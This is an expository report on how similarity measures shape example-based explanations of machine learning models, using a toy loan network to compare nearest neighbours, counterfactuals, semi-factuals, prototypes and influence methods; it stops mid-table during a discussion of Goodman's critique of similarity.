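# Similarity in Example-Based Explanations, and How to Make It Reflect the Model

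## What example-based explanations are

An example-based explanation accounts for a machine learning model's output by showing other data points. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan application and the loan officer wants to know why. The explanation might be two or three earlier applications that resemble the new one and that the model also approves. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence also call these methods instance-based, record-based or case-based, as the scoping review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. All such methods require someone to choose a formula for how similar two data points are.

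### Models, queries and search sets

In this report, a model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes a data point, such as the figures on a loan application, and returns a prediction, which can be a class ("approve" or "deny") or a quantity such as a price. A training algorithm uses data points with correct answers, called labels, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels. The parameters stay fixed after training.

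Neural networks are hard to interpret. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) describes the older, simpler kind as three layers of nodes: an input layer that holds the features of the data point, a hidden layer, and an output layer that delivers the prediction. Each hidden node typically takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a non-linear function. The outputs of the hidden layer are called its activations or latent features, and the space they lie in is a latent space. Deep networks stack many hidden layers. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what each hidden node represents, and the result rarely has an obvious meaning.

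The query is the input whose prediction is to be explained. The search set is the set of data points from which the examples are chosen, usually the training set, because the model's parameters were learned from it. A similarity measure, used to choose the examples, is a function that scores how alike two data points are. A distance does the same in reverse, giving smaller values to points that are more alike. According to the *API* documentation for Xplique, a software library for explanation methods, the user supplies a dataset of cases, the number k of examples to return, a distance, and a projection, which maps raw inputs to the space where the distance is computed.

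### Showing cases instead of scoring features

The more common way to explain a prediction is to score each feature of the query by how much it mattered. These scores, called an attribution, can be shown as a ranked list for a house price or a coloured overlay on the pixels of a photograph. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a user study built around loan requests, presented its feature-based explanation as a bar chart of how strongly each feature counted for or against the prediction.

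Examples show features together instead of scoring each one separately. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) compared feature scores and similar examples, among other forms of explanation, in interviews with 32 laypeople using paper-style mock-ups for tasks in health, safety, finance and education. Feature scores were simple to read but could give people an illusion of causality. Similar examples let people check a decision by analogy, but unannotated examples did not show which features to compare.

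More fundamentally, an attribution is a claim about the model that can be right or wrong, whereas a training example is a record that existed before the model did. The example can convey something about the model only because a method selected it over other records. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* accordingly warns that example-based explanations usually give no direct insight into a model's internal functioning.

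When an example's attributes are close to those of the query, the reader infers that the predictions will be close too (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, *Comparables XAI*, 2026). Lawyers in common-law systems argue from precedent in this way. According to *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025), they cite cases with similar outcomes and also cases that look similar but ended differently, to show what separates the outcomes. The inference fails when the available examples differ too much from the query because, Zhang and colleagues argue, such examples cannot faithfully represent how the model would decide on it.

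Examples can also expose errors in the training data. Keane and Kenny show an image classifier that misclassifies an image of a 6 as a 0. The training images retrieved to explain the mistake look like sixes but are labeled 0. A map of important pixels would have shown which parts of the image the prediction depended on, but it would not have revealed the bad labels.

### Case-based reasoning and nearest neighbours

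The idea is older than its use on neural networks. Case-based reasoning is a branch of artificial intelligence that solves a new problem by recalling a similar past one and reusing what worked. Janet Kolodner built one of its first systems, CYRUS, at Yale in the early 1980s to answer questions about the travels and meetings of the former US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. In *Case-Based Reasoning*, Aamodt and Plaza (1994) set out what became the field's standard cycle: retrieve the most similar case, reuse its solution, revise that solution if it fails, and retain the new experience for later. Example-based explanation usually borrows only the retrieval step.

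Aamodt and Plaza give the example of a physician whose patient reminds him of someone he treated two weeks earlier, so he reuses that diagnosis. They add that the reminder must come from important symptoms and not, say, from hair colour. In a medical system, an expert can specify which symptoms are important. In an explanation of a trained model, the important features are the ones the model's prediction depends on, even if a doctor might think them absurd.

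The usual retrieval procedure is k-nearest-neighbour search, or k-NN: compute the distance from the query to every point in the search set and keep the k closest. Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers*, write the distance between a query q and a data point x as a weighted sum over features. For numerical features it is

d(q, x) = Σⱼ wⱼ |qⱼ − xⱼ|,

where qⱼ and xⱼ are the values of feature j and wⱼ is the weight of that feature. They first rescale numerical features to run from 0 to 1, because otherwise a feature in large units would swamp the rest. For a category such as marital status, the difference is 0 if the values match and 1 if they do not. Two other measures turn up constantly:

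- Euclidean distance, √(Σⱼ (qⱼ − xⱼ)²), is the ordinary straight-line distance.
- Cosine similarity, Σⱼ qⱼxⱼ / (‖q‖ ‖x‖), where ‖q‖ is the length of the vector q, compares directions and ignores lengths.

The choice among such measures can change which neighbour is nearest. Cunningham and Delany compare the distances from (1, 1) to (5, 1) and (4, 4). The point (5, 1) is 4 away whether one adds up the coordinate differences, takes the Euclidean distance, or uses the analogous formula with cubes and a cube root. The point (4, 4) is 6, 4.24 and 3.78 away respectively, so it is nearer only under the cubic formula.

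k-NN began as a classifier in its own right. To classify a query, it takes the k nearest training points and lets them vote, sometimes giving closer points a heavier vote. If two of three neighbours are denied applications, the query is a denial. Anyone who asks why can look at the three neighbours, and those neighbours really are the reason, since the prediction is nothing more than their vote.

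### Explaining after training, or by design

A neural network's prediction involves no such vote. The training examples shaped the network's parameters, but the network does not look them up when it makes a prediction. One response is to build a model that uses examples to make its predictions. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) describes several such models, including ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares patches of the input with stored patches from training images and computes the class from the similarity scores. Such a model is explainable by design, but it requires adopting a particular architecture before training starts.

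The other response is to leave the trained model unchanged and retrieve examples for it afterwards. Keane and Kenny call this "post-hoc explanation-by-example", and study systems in which a network makes the predictions and a separate k-NN system over the same data supplies the cases. Most of the literature on similarity measures concerns this approach because it works with existing models. But the retrieved cases take no part in the prediction, so only the similarity measure that picks them can tie them to the model.

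Faithfulness and plausibility, which coincide in the k-NN classifier, can therefore differ. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is the degree to which the explanation convinces its reader. A loan officer may find a retrieved application convincing because it matches the query on income and age, even though the prediction depended on something else. Examples are reputed to be good at convincing readers, but there was little evidence for this when Keane and Kenny surveyed the literature. Fewer than five of the papers they examined had adequately tested on users whether cases make a model easier to interpret.

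### The formats

The same data point can serve as a different kind of explanation, depending on how it relates to the query and to the model. The literature distinguishes these formats:

- A *factual example* is a data point shown because it is similar to the query, usually with the same prediction.
- A *counterfactual example* is the data point closest to the query that the model predicts differently.
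- A *semi-factual example* is a data point far from the query that the model still predicts the same way.
- An *influential example* is a training point whose removal from the training set would change the model, or its prediction for the query, more than the removal of most others.
- A *prototype* is a data point chosen to represent a class or a whole dataset.

For an applicant whom a bank's model approves, the counterfactual would be the most similar applicant whom the model turns down, and the semi-factual would support a sentence such as "even with this much more debt, the answer is still yes". Prototypes need no query, and neither do influential examples when they are the training points that most shaped the model as a whole. Some methods add criticisms, which are data points that the prototypes represent badly. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) observes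 that prototypes drawn mainly from a majority group may not tell members of a minority much.

The definition of a factual example includes the word "usually" because researchers disagree about whether the example must have the same outcome as the query. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* requires the same outcome. Jin and colleagues count any data point with similar features as a similar example, whatever the model predicts for it. Poché and colleagues observe that retrieval methods do not always check whether the predictions match, and that an example meant to support a prediction confuses the user when the model predicted the opposite for it. Requiring the same outcome avoids that confusion, but it can also hide that the model treats the cases most similar to the query differently, which a loan officer might well want to know.

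### Natural and generated examples

An explanatory example can be a real record or a generated one, made for instance by altering the query's features until the prediction changes. Most recent work on counterfactuals uses generated examples. This report is about natural examples, which are taken directly from existing data.

Unlike real examples, generated ones may be unrealistic. Poché and colleagues also use "plausibility" for this realism, though here the word describes the data point and not the explanation. Real data occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, since almost every random grid of pixels is noise. A generated image may fall outside that part, and people cannot interpret an example that could not occur. Even an image close to a real one may not be a meaningful alternative, because a change too slight to notice can flip a fragile network's prediction. Poché and colleagues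 judged in 2023 that even the newest image generators did not consistently give plausible results. Better generators would reduce this problem but not remove it, because nobody has defined exactly which data are realistic. Readers must also trust the generator, which is a second model, in order to understand the model being explained.

Natural examples are realistic by definition, but they have drawbacks. The search set may contain nothing close to the query, which hurts counterfactuals most because a good one must be near the query and differ from it in few features. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* points out that showing a real record can also disclose someone's private data, which matters a good deal when the record is a loan file. Zhang and colleagues combine real and hypothetical examples by starting with a real case, such as a house with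 a known price, and adjusting it through a series of hypothetical steps until it matches the query.

### A network small enough to work by hand

A toy loan model makes the choice of examples concrete. It has three inputs, x1, x2 and x3. One can think of x1 as income, x2 as debt and x3 as some detail on the form that turned out not to matter. There are two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2)

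ReLU is a common non-linear function that leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0. The network has no biases. Its score is

f = 2 h1 + 0.1 h2,

and a score above 3 means "approve". The input x3 has zero weight, so no change to it can alter the score.

The query is q = (3, 1, 0). Its hidden activations are h1 = 3 − 1 = 2 and h2 = 1, which gives f = 2 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.1, and the model approves. The search set holds three training examples, A, B and C, whose labels all agree with the model's prediction.

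| | x1 | x2 | x3 | h1 | h2 | f | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4.1 | approve |
| A | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.15 | deny |
| B | 2.2 | 1 | 4 | 1.2 | 1 | 2.5 | deny |
| C | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4.3 | approve |

In all four rows, x1 is larger than x2 and both are positive, so neither ReLU changes its input and the score reduces to f = 2 x1 − 1.9 x2.

Suppose the applicant behind q asks why the bank approved the application, and the loan officer may show one of three earlier files, A, B or C. A is within half a unit of q on every input, but the model denies A. The model also denies B, which has the same debt as q and a somewhat lower income, and differs widely on the one input that has no effect. The model approves C, but C's income and debt are both two units higher than q's. Which of the three explains the approval of q?

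## Where similarity enters each kind of explanation

The format of the explanation and the loan officer's measure of similarity determine which of the three files explains the approval. Xplique provides similar examples, counterfactuals, semi-factuals and prototypes through one interface. Each format has its own search, but all of them use a distance. This suggests that every example-based explanation depends on a similarity measure, though Xplique's list leaves out influential examples, which are the hardest format to fit under that claim.

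### Factual and counterfactual examples

Let h(x) be the model's prediction for a data point x, and let "argmin" stand for the point at which a quantity is smallest. The factual example for a query q is then

factual(q) = argmin dist(q, x), over all x in the search set.

The counterfactual example has the same formula with one restriction:

counterfactual(q) = argmin dist(q, x), over all x with h(x) ≠ h(q).

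In case-based reasoning, this second point has an older name, the nearest unlike neighbour. Poché and colleagues note that researchers first used it only to find other examples. They know of just one method that shows it to users as an explanation in its own right.

With Euclidean distance on the raw inputs, the loan files lie at these distances from q = (3, 1, 0):

- A: √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71 (deny)
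- C: √(2² + 2²) = 2.83 (approve)
- B: √(0.8² + 4²) = 4.08 (deny)

A is the nearest example and one of the two denied files, so it is also the nearest unlike neighbour. The loan officer could use A to show the applicant both what kind of application the bank approves and what kind it denies, but only the second use makes sense because A was denied. If a factual example must share the query's prediction, the officer has to skip A and show C, which is four times as far away.

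*Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the neighbours as a surrogate, a simple model that stands in for the one being explained, when that model is not itself a nearest-neighbour classifier. In the loan example, the network approves q, but the surrogate denies it, whether it uses the single nearest neighbour or a two-to-one majority of the three files.

### Semi-factuals and the KLEOR methods

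For a semi-factual, Poché and colleagues turn the minimum into a maximum:

semi-factual(q) = argmax dist(q, x), over all x with h(x) = h(q).

Taken literally, this formula picks the most distant training point that shares the prediction. For an approved applicant, that might be a millionaire with no debts, whose approval is unsurprising. A useful semi-factual has to lie towards the decision boundary, the surface in the input space where the prediction changes. Most methods therefore replace plain distance with a more elaborate criterion.

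Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, start from a conversation in a bar. A friend tells you that you are over the legal limit for driving. Someone who drank exactly as much as you and failed a breath test would be a good precedent, but if no such person exists, the friend should cite someone who drank less than you and still failed. Such a case lies between you and the decision boundary. To find one, Cummins and Bridge first locate the nearest miss, their name for the nearest unlike neighbour. They then choose among the cases x that have the same class as the query, by one of three rules:

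- *Sim-Miss* picks the x most similar to the miss.
- *Global-Sim* does the same, but admits only cases with Sim(q, x) > Sim(q, miss), so that x is closer to the query than the miss is.
- *Attr-Sim* makes that comparison feature by feature. It prefers the cases that pass on the most features, and among those picks the one most similar to the miss.

Global-Sim accounts for irregularly shaped classes. If the query's class curves around the miss, the case in that class closest to the miss may lie beyond it, far from the path from q to the boundary.

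A KLEOR method uses similarity to find the miss, to rank the candidates against it and, in two of the variants, to check that the candidate lies between the query and the miss. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) describes the chosen case as the one closest to the miss and furthest from the query, but no term in the original definitions rewards distance from the query. That distance is a by-product of moving towards the miss. Other semi-factual methods do not use a counterfactual as a guide. *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys* (2024) compares the two families and points out that both look for points far from the query, so both need a distance measure.

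The loan files make a poor search set for this purpose. Sim-Miss returns C because it is the only approved file. Global-Sim rules C out because it is further from q than A is, and Attr-Sim rules it out because it is no closer to q than A on any feature. When this happens, the systems of Cummins and Bridge fall back on the nearest case of the same class, which is again C. But C is a less marginal approval than the query, because its higher income more than makes up for its higher debt. C scores 4.3 and the query 4.1, against a threshold of 3.

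In the system that KLEOR replaced, a domain expert drew a utility curve for each feature and each class instead of using an ordinary similarity measure. When the verdict to support was "over the limit", someone who drank two units less than the person in the query scored higher than someone who drank two units more. A similarity measure cannot make that distinction, since it treats both people as equally far from the query. This is a first exception to the general claim, though the expert's curves also gave lower scores to cases too far from the query.

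Cummins and Bridge compared the approaches on data from 127 people in Dublin pubs, each described by five features and a breathalyser reading. They showed pairs of retrieved cases to 30 staff and students in their department and asked which case better convinced them of the prediction. Sim-Miss beat the expert's curves by 27 votes to 2, and Attr-Sim beat them by 22 to 6. A later survey, *Even if Explanations* (2023), reports that people thought the two kinds of explanation equally good, which understates the result.

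The votes measure plausibility, as Cummins and Bridge acknowledge. Their goal was to justify predictions to users, not to show how the system reached them. Their classifier was a k-NN system that used the same similarity measure as the explanations, so the measure had a part in the prediction. Nothing guarantees that it does when someone applies KLEOR to a neural network.

### Prototypes

Prototype methods have no query, so they compare training points with each other. They usually do this with a kernel, a symmetric similarity function that equals an inner product in some feature space. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The constant γ sets how fast it falls.

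Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, introduced a method called MMD-critic. The letters MMD stand for maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much two sets of points differ by the distance between their averages in the kernel's feature space. MMD-critic looks for a small set S of prototypes with a low discrepancy from the whole dataset of n points. That is the same as making the following quantity large:

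J(S) = (2 / n|S|) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (1 / |S|²) Σⱼ Σₗ k(xⱼ, xₗ),

where i runs over the whole dataset, j and l run over the prototypes, and |S| is their number. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides with the same title, labels the two terms relevancy and redundancy. Relevancy is high when the prototypes resemble many data points, and redundancy is high when they resemble each other. The algorithm adds prototypes one at a time, always taking the one that raises J the most.

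For a single prototype, the redundancy term is the same for every point, so the choice depends only on relevancy. Among the loan files, the prototype is A for any value of γ, because A is closer to both B and C than they are to each other. With raw distance, A is the nearest example, the nearest unlike neighbour and the prototype.

MMD-critic uses the same kernel to find criticisms. For each point x, it takes the average similarity of x to the whole dataset and subtracts the average similarity of x to the prototypes. A large positive difference means that the prototypes underrepresent the data around x, and a large negative one means that they overrepresent it. MMD-critic selects the points with the largest absolute differences as criticisms, using an extra term to keep them from all being alike.

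*ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) gives each prototype zⱼ its own weight wⱼ of at least 0, and tries to make Σⱼ wⱼ k(zⱼ, x) match the average similarity between x and the data, for every x. At each step, the algorithm takes each remaining candidate's average similarity to the data and subtracts the similarity that the weighted prototypes already account for. It adds the candidate with the largest remainder and then recalculates all the weights. When Gurumoorthy and colleagues skewed a set of handwritten digits towards a single digit, the algorithm chose more prototypes of that digit and gave them more weight.

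Neither J(S) nor the ProtoDash objective contains the model, so prototypes can convey information about a model only through the kernel. Researchers have chosen the kernel's inputs freely. Kim and colleagues compared handwritten digits pixel by pixel. For photographs of dogs, they compared 2,048 numbers per image, taken from a network that other researchers had trained and that nobody was trying to explain.

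In ProtoPNet the similarity measure is part of the model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built it to recognise 200 species of birds. Its early layers turn a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, each of which describes a patch of the image. The network also stores prototype vectors, ten per species. During training, each prototype moves onto the nearest patch vector from a training image of its species. To classify a new image, the network scores it against each prototype pⱼ:

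sⱼ = max over patches z of log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ), where d = ‖z − pⱼ‖

and ε is a small constant. The score is log(1/ε), a large number, if some patch matches the prototype exactly, and it shrinks towards 0 as the best match gets worse. A weighted sum of the scores then decides the species. For one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the score was 3.954 against the head of a clay-colored sparrow and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. A different similarity measure would have changed these scores and possibly the prediction, as it would in k-NN.

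### A weight times a kernel

Influential examples come from a different kind of calculation. A method assigns each training point a number for its effect on the prediction for the query, and shows the points with the largest numbers. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, ask what form such numbers can take if they are to behave sensibly. Write φ(i → x) for the effect of training point i on the model's output f(x). Tsai and colleagues propose six axioms:

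- *Efficiency.* The effects of all training points add up to the output: Σᵢ φ(i → x) = f(x).
- *Self-explanation.* A training point with no effect on itself has no effect on anything: if φ(i → i) = 0, then φ(i → x) = 0 for every x.
- *Symmetric zero.* For two points that each affect themselves, a lack of effect is mutual: if φ(i → j) = 0, then φ(j → i) = 0.
- *Symmetric cycle.* Around any closed loop of training points, the product of the effects is the same in both directions. For three points, φ(1→2) φ(2→3) φ(3→1) = φ(1→3) φ(3→2) φ(2→1).
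- *Continuity.* A tiny change to the query makes only a tiny change to the effects: φ(i → x′) approaches φ(i → x) as x′ approaches x.
- *Irreducibility.* For any selection of training points, the matrix of their effects on one another has a determinant of at least 0.

Their theorem states that an explanation satisfies the last five of these axioms if and only if

φ(i → x) = αᵢ K(xᵢ, x),

where αᵢ is a real number and K is a continuous, positive-definite kernel. The example weight αᵢ depends only on the training point. All dependence on the query sits in K, which is a similarity measure. If efficiency also holds, the model's output equals Σᵢ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x). Few models have exactly that form for a given kernel, so in practice Tsai and colleagues settle for an approximation.

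Three training points are enough to show why the cycle axiom leads to this result. Suppose a method has produced these effects:

| Effect of | on 1 | on 2 | on 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| point 1 | | 3 | 2 |
| point 2 | 6 | | 8 |
| point 3 | 6 | 12 | |

The table is not symmetric: point 2 affects point 1 twice as strongly as the reverse. If the effects have the form αᵢK, the kernel cancels from the ratio φ(2→1) / φ(1→2), and what remains is α₂/α₁. Setting α₁ = 1 gives α₂ = 6/3 = 2, and in the same way α₃ = 6/2 = 3. (The appendix to the paper prints this ratio upside down, which must be a slip, because the rest of the proof fails with it.) Dividing each row by its weight leaves

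| Similarity of | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| point 1 | | 3 | 2 |
| point 2 | 3 | | 4 |
| point 3 | 2 | 4 | |

This table is symmetric. The entries that involve point 1 match because the weights were chosen to make them match. The two 4s match only because the original effects satisfy the cycle axiom: 3 × 8 × 6 = 2 × 12 × 6 = 144. If the effect of point 3 on point 2 were 15 instead of 12, the products would be 144 and 180, the last row would have a 5 where the row above has a 4, and no choice of weights could make the table symmetric.

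The example also shows that accepting the cycle axiom means accepting most of the theorem. When none of the effects is zero, the axiom is equivalent to saying that the table splits into row weights and a symmetric remainder. Tsai and colleagues motivate the axiom as a sort of conservation law and as a generalisation of the symmetry requirement in the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Neither motivation gives much reason to expect the effects of training points on a real network to obey it. Tsai and colleagues describe continuity and irreducibility as mainly technical conditions for making the symmetric remainder a proper kernel.

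The theorem as stated also conflicts with the irreducibility axiom. Applied to a single training point, the axiom requires φ(i → i) ≥ 0. The theorem allows the weight αᵢ to be any real number, but a negative αᵢ makes φ(i → i) negative whenever K(xᵢ, xᵢ) is positive. Negative weights arise in one of the paper's own methods, where the weight under squared loss is proportional to the label minus the prediction, so it is negative whenever the prediction exceeds the label.

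Some established methods also fall outside the theorem. TracInCP, a version of TracIn, computes a weight times a kernel at each of several saved stages of training and adds up the results. Each stage has its own kernel, so the sum need not be a single weight times a single kernel. If the table of effects above is the first stage, and all weights and similarities are 1 at a second stage, every effect rises by 1. The two products around the loop, which were equal, become 4 × 9 × 7 = 252 and 3 × 13 × 7 = 273. Tsai and colleagues treat TracInCP as an extension of their framework to several kernels. It did best on one of the four datasets in their own deletion experiments, so breaking the cycle axiom does not seem to harm a method much.

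The theorem covers only explanations that assign a number to every training point for every query. Retrieving similar examples fits this description, with all weights equal to 1. A Gaussian kernel ranks training points in the same order as Euclidean distance. A counterfactual search adds a filter on the predictions. The theorem does not cover prototypes because they have no query, although the ProtoDash sum Σⱼ wⱼ k(zⱼ, x) has much the same form.

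### Influence without a similarity term

The most direct way to find out how a training point affected a prediction is to train the model again without it. This is leave-one-out retraining, and it defines the effect as

φ(i → q) = f(q), trained on all points − f(q), trained on all points except i.

The formula contains no distance or kernel. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) divides the field into methods that retrain the model and methods that estimate influence from how well the gradients of training and test points align. Only the second group uses a form of similarity, gradient alignment, since retraining doesn't compare data points.

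Data Shapley goes further in the same direction. It applies the Shapley value to training data by treating the points as players and the performance of the trained model as the payoff. If V(S) is the performance of a model trained on the subset S, the value of point i is its average contribution over all the subsets it could join:

value(i) = (1/n) Σ over S without i of [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

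where C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. Even the three loan files have eight subsets, counting the empty one, and each needs its own V. The formula has no similarity term, and it has no individual query either. Tsai and colleagues make this contrast with their own framework, in which the explanation concerns one particular prediction. In their terms, data Shapley supplies an example weight and nothing to multiply it by.

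As a statement about definitions, then, the general claim is false. A weaker version has more going for it, because similarity can reappear when one works out what retraining does. Take a linear regression with one feature and no constant, so that the prediction for x is θx, fitted by least squares. Removing training point i changes the prediction for q by exactly

φ(i → q) = [eᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)] × [xᵢ x_q / Σⱼ xⱼ²],

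where eᵢ is the label of point i minus its prediction and hᵢ = xᵢ² / Σⱼ xⱼ². The first bracket depends only on the training point, and the second is a kernel. As a check, let the training points be x = 1 with label 1 and x = 2 with label 3. The fit gives θ = 1.4, or θ = 1 without the second point, so the prediction at x = 10 drops from 14 to 10. The formula gives a weight of 0.2 / (1 − 0.8) = 1 and a kernel value of 2 × 10 / 5 = 4, which agrees. Nobody put a similarity measure into this calculation. It came out of the way the model fits its data.

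K can be uninformative as a similarity measure. A model that ignores its input and always predicts the average label also has effects of the form αᵢK, but K is constant. Removing a given training point therefore shifts every prediction by the same amount, and every query is equally similar to all training points.

A training example can also be very similar to the query and have little or no leave-one-out effect. If the training set contains two copies of an application, removing one may change almost nothing because the other is still there. Both copies then get an effect near zero, however closely they resemble the query. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that related training points can have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their individual effects. Similar examples can also have no effect in a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1, even though its predictions depend only on similarity.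 Removing the nearest neighbour changes the prediction only if the next nearest has a different label.

Similarity remains central in practice because the alternative, leave-one-out retraining, takes as many training runs as there are training points, and its result for a given point can depend on the random seed. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that estimation has become the preferred approach for this reason. Several of the best-known estimators, including influence functions and representer points, multiply a weight by a kernel. So anyone who wants examples for a particular prediction but cannot retrain the model thousands of times ends up choosing a similarity measure, whether or not it is described as one.

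### Where the search fails

A k-NN search always returns k points, even when all of them are far from the query. Poché and colleagues warn that this happens when the data are sparse in the space used to measure distance, and that the relevance of such distant points is doubtful.

A stricter definition of a good example gives a better example when one exists, but more often no stored case meets it. Cummins and Bridge measured how often this happens by randomly splitting their pub data, which had five features and two classes, into 85 stored cases and 42 queries, 100 times. Sim-Miss found no case that met its conditions for 20% of queries, Attr-Sim for 24% and Global-Sim for 41%. The expert's utility curves, which require only that the case have the right class, found none for 5%.

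Comparing each new query with every training point is also too slow for a very large dataset. Poché and colleagues point to faster search techniques, so this is the easiest of the difficulties to solve, and the search needs much less computation than retraining.

Neighbours with a different prediction are harder to deal with, and filtering by prediction solves only part of the problem. In the loan example, the filter removes A but leaves C, a distant file with a comfortable approval. For semi-factuals, even the nearest miss can mislead. Suppose a k-NN classifier with k = 3 assigns a query to one class by two votes to one. The neighbour from the other class is the nearest miss, but it is surrounded by cases of the query's own class, and a case between it and the query is no closer to the real boundary than the query is. Cummins and Bridge avoid this by accepting a miss only if it is further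 from the nearest case of the query's class than the query is. This solves the problem of choosing the miss, but two examples still cannot show the shape of the boundary between them. Poché and colleagues point out that a straight line from a semi-factual to a counterfactual may cross the boundary several times.

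## Why distance between raw inputs does not explain the model

The distances in the loan example so far (0.71 for A, 2.83 for C and 4.08 for B) are computed from the numbers on the application forms, without using the network. If the bank replaced the network, A would still be the closest file to q, even if the new network predicted badly or had random parameters.

Anyone can compute the distance between raw inputs before a model exists, so it ranks the examples in the same order for every model. An explanation that would be the same for every model cannot show how one particular model reached its prediction. The model randomization test, which a later section describes, applies this reasoning in an experiment. The ranking describes the dataset, so Poché and colleagues call the result a data-centric analysis. In its documentation on projections, DEEL, the research project behind Xplique,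 also questions whether a method that uses such distances explains the model at all.

The argument does not apply to a k-NN classifier that uses raw distance, because its predictions come from that same ranking.

### Letting in the model's output

The formulas for factual and counterfactual examples can use the model to check whether two predictions match, but this filter uses only the predicted class. A simple rule that approves anyone whose income x1 is above 2.8 agrees with the network on q and on all three files. Raw distance with this filter therefore selects C as the factual example and A as the counterfactual for both. Yet the rule ignores debt, while the network gives it almost as much weight as income. An applicant deciding whether to pay off a debt before applying cannot learn from these examples whether the bank uses the rule or the network.

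Comparing scores instead of classes does not help much. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, reject this option because a network can produce the same output for different reasons. In the loan network, an applicant with no income and a debt of 41 has h1 = 0 and h2 = 41, so the score is 0.1 × 41 = 4.1. This is also the score of q, which gets nearly all of its 4.1 points from h1.

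A better defence of raw distance is that a small change to the input usually changes the output only slightly. Around q, the score is 2 x1 − 1.9 x2, so it changes by at most √(2² + 1.9²) = 2.76 for each unit of distance. The score of q is 1.1 above the threshold, so the network must approve every file within 1.1 / 2.76 = 0.40 of q, and any such file would be a sound factual example.

A is 0.71 away, so it has no such guarantee. The radius of 0.40 also depends on the network's parameters, so a different network would have a different radius. Beyond that radius, the direction of the difference matters as much as its size, but raw distance measures only size. A has a lower income and a higher debt than q, and both differences lower the score, by 1.95 points in total, which is about the most a step of 0.71 could lower it. C has a higher income and a higher debt, and their effects on the score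 nearly cancel, so a step four times as long changes the score by only 0.2.

### Columns, units and pixels

Raw distance also counts features that have no effect on the prediction. The squared distance from q to B is 0.8² + 4² = 16.64, and 16 of that comes from x3, which has zero weight in the network. Without x3, B would be 0.80 away, nearly as close as A. A real application form may have many such columns, and together they can determine which files count as neighbours.

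The distances also depend on the units of each feature. Cunningham and Delany advised rescaling each feature to run from 0 to 1. Doing this with the lowest and highest values in the three files changes the distances to 0.31 for A, 1.04 for B and 1.23 for C, so B moves ahead of C. The network could make exactly the same predictions from the rescaled inputs if its first-layer weights changed to match, so rescaling can reorder the "explanations" without changing the model's behaviour.

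For images, the usual raw distance compares two pictures pixel by pixel. Charpiat and colleagues note that it can change a lot when someone shifts or rotates an image so slightly that the eye barely notices, especially if the image has a fine texture. A row of six pixels is enough to show this. Let 1 stand for white and 0 for black:

- Stripes: 1 0 1 0 1 0
- The same stripes, shifted by one pixel: 0 1 0 1 0 1
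- Plain grey: 0.5 0.5 0.5 0.5 0.5 0.5

The distance from the stripes to the shifted stripes is √6 = 2.45, the largest possible for a row of this length. The distance from the stripes to plain grey is √(6 × 0.25) = 1.22. A search by pixel distance would therefore return plain grey ahead of the same stripes shifted by one pixel. Two images can also have similar pixel values and very different content, as DEEL points out.

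In these examples, raw distance does not match human perception, but it may still match the model. If a network reacts strongly to a one-pixel shift, a large distance between the two striped rows may describe that network better than a human observer's judgment would.

Image researchers have used *perceptual losses* to make similarity measures match perception more closely. They feed both images to a standard pretrained network, often VGG, and compare its activations. But Charpiat and colleagues object that this measures similarity in VGG's representation, not in that of the network in use. The neighbours are still the same whichever model we want to explain, so the three-step argument applies again.

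### Similar in what respects?

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, Goodman (1972) calls similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". His main complaint is that the statement "a is similar to b" is incomplete unless it specifies in what respects. He imagines three glasses. The first holds water, the second holds hydrochloric acid, and the third holds water coloured red by a drop of vegetable dye. The first two look more alike because both liquids are colourless, but for someone who is thirsty, the first and third are the similar ones. File A is like the acid because it looks the most like q but differs from it in the respect that matters.

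Goodman argues that we cannot avoid choosing respects by counting all the properties two things share, because that count is the same for any two things. Satosi Watanabe had reached a similar result in 1969 and named it the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it implies that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

The loan files can show how the theorem works. Start with two properties, "x1 is below 3" and "x3 is zero". Combining them with "and", "or" and "not" gives eight properties that differ in which files have them:

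| Property | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 below 3 | yes | yes | no |
| x3 zero | yes | no | yes |
| exactly one of the two | no | yes | yes |
| both | yes | no | no |
| x1 below 3, x3 not zero | no | yes | no |
| x1 not below 3 | no | no | yes |
| at least one of the two | yes | yes | yes |
| neither | no | no | no |

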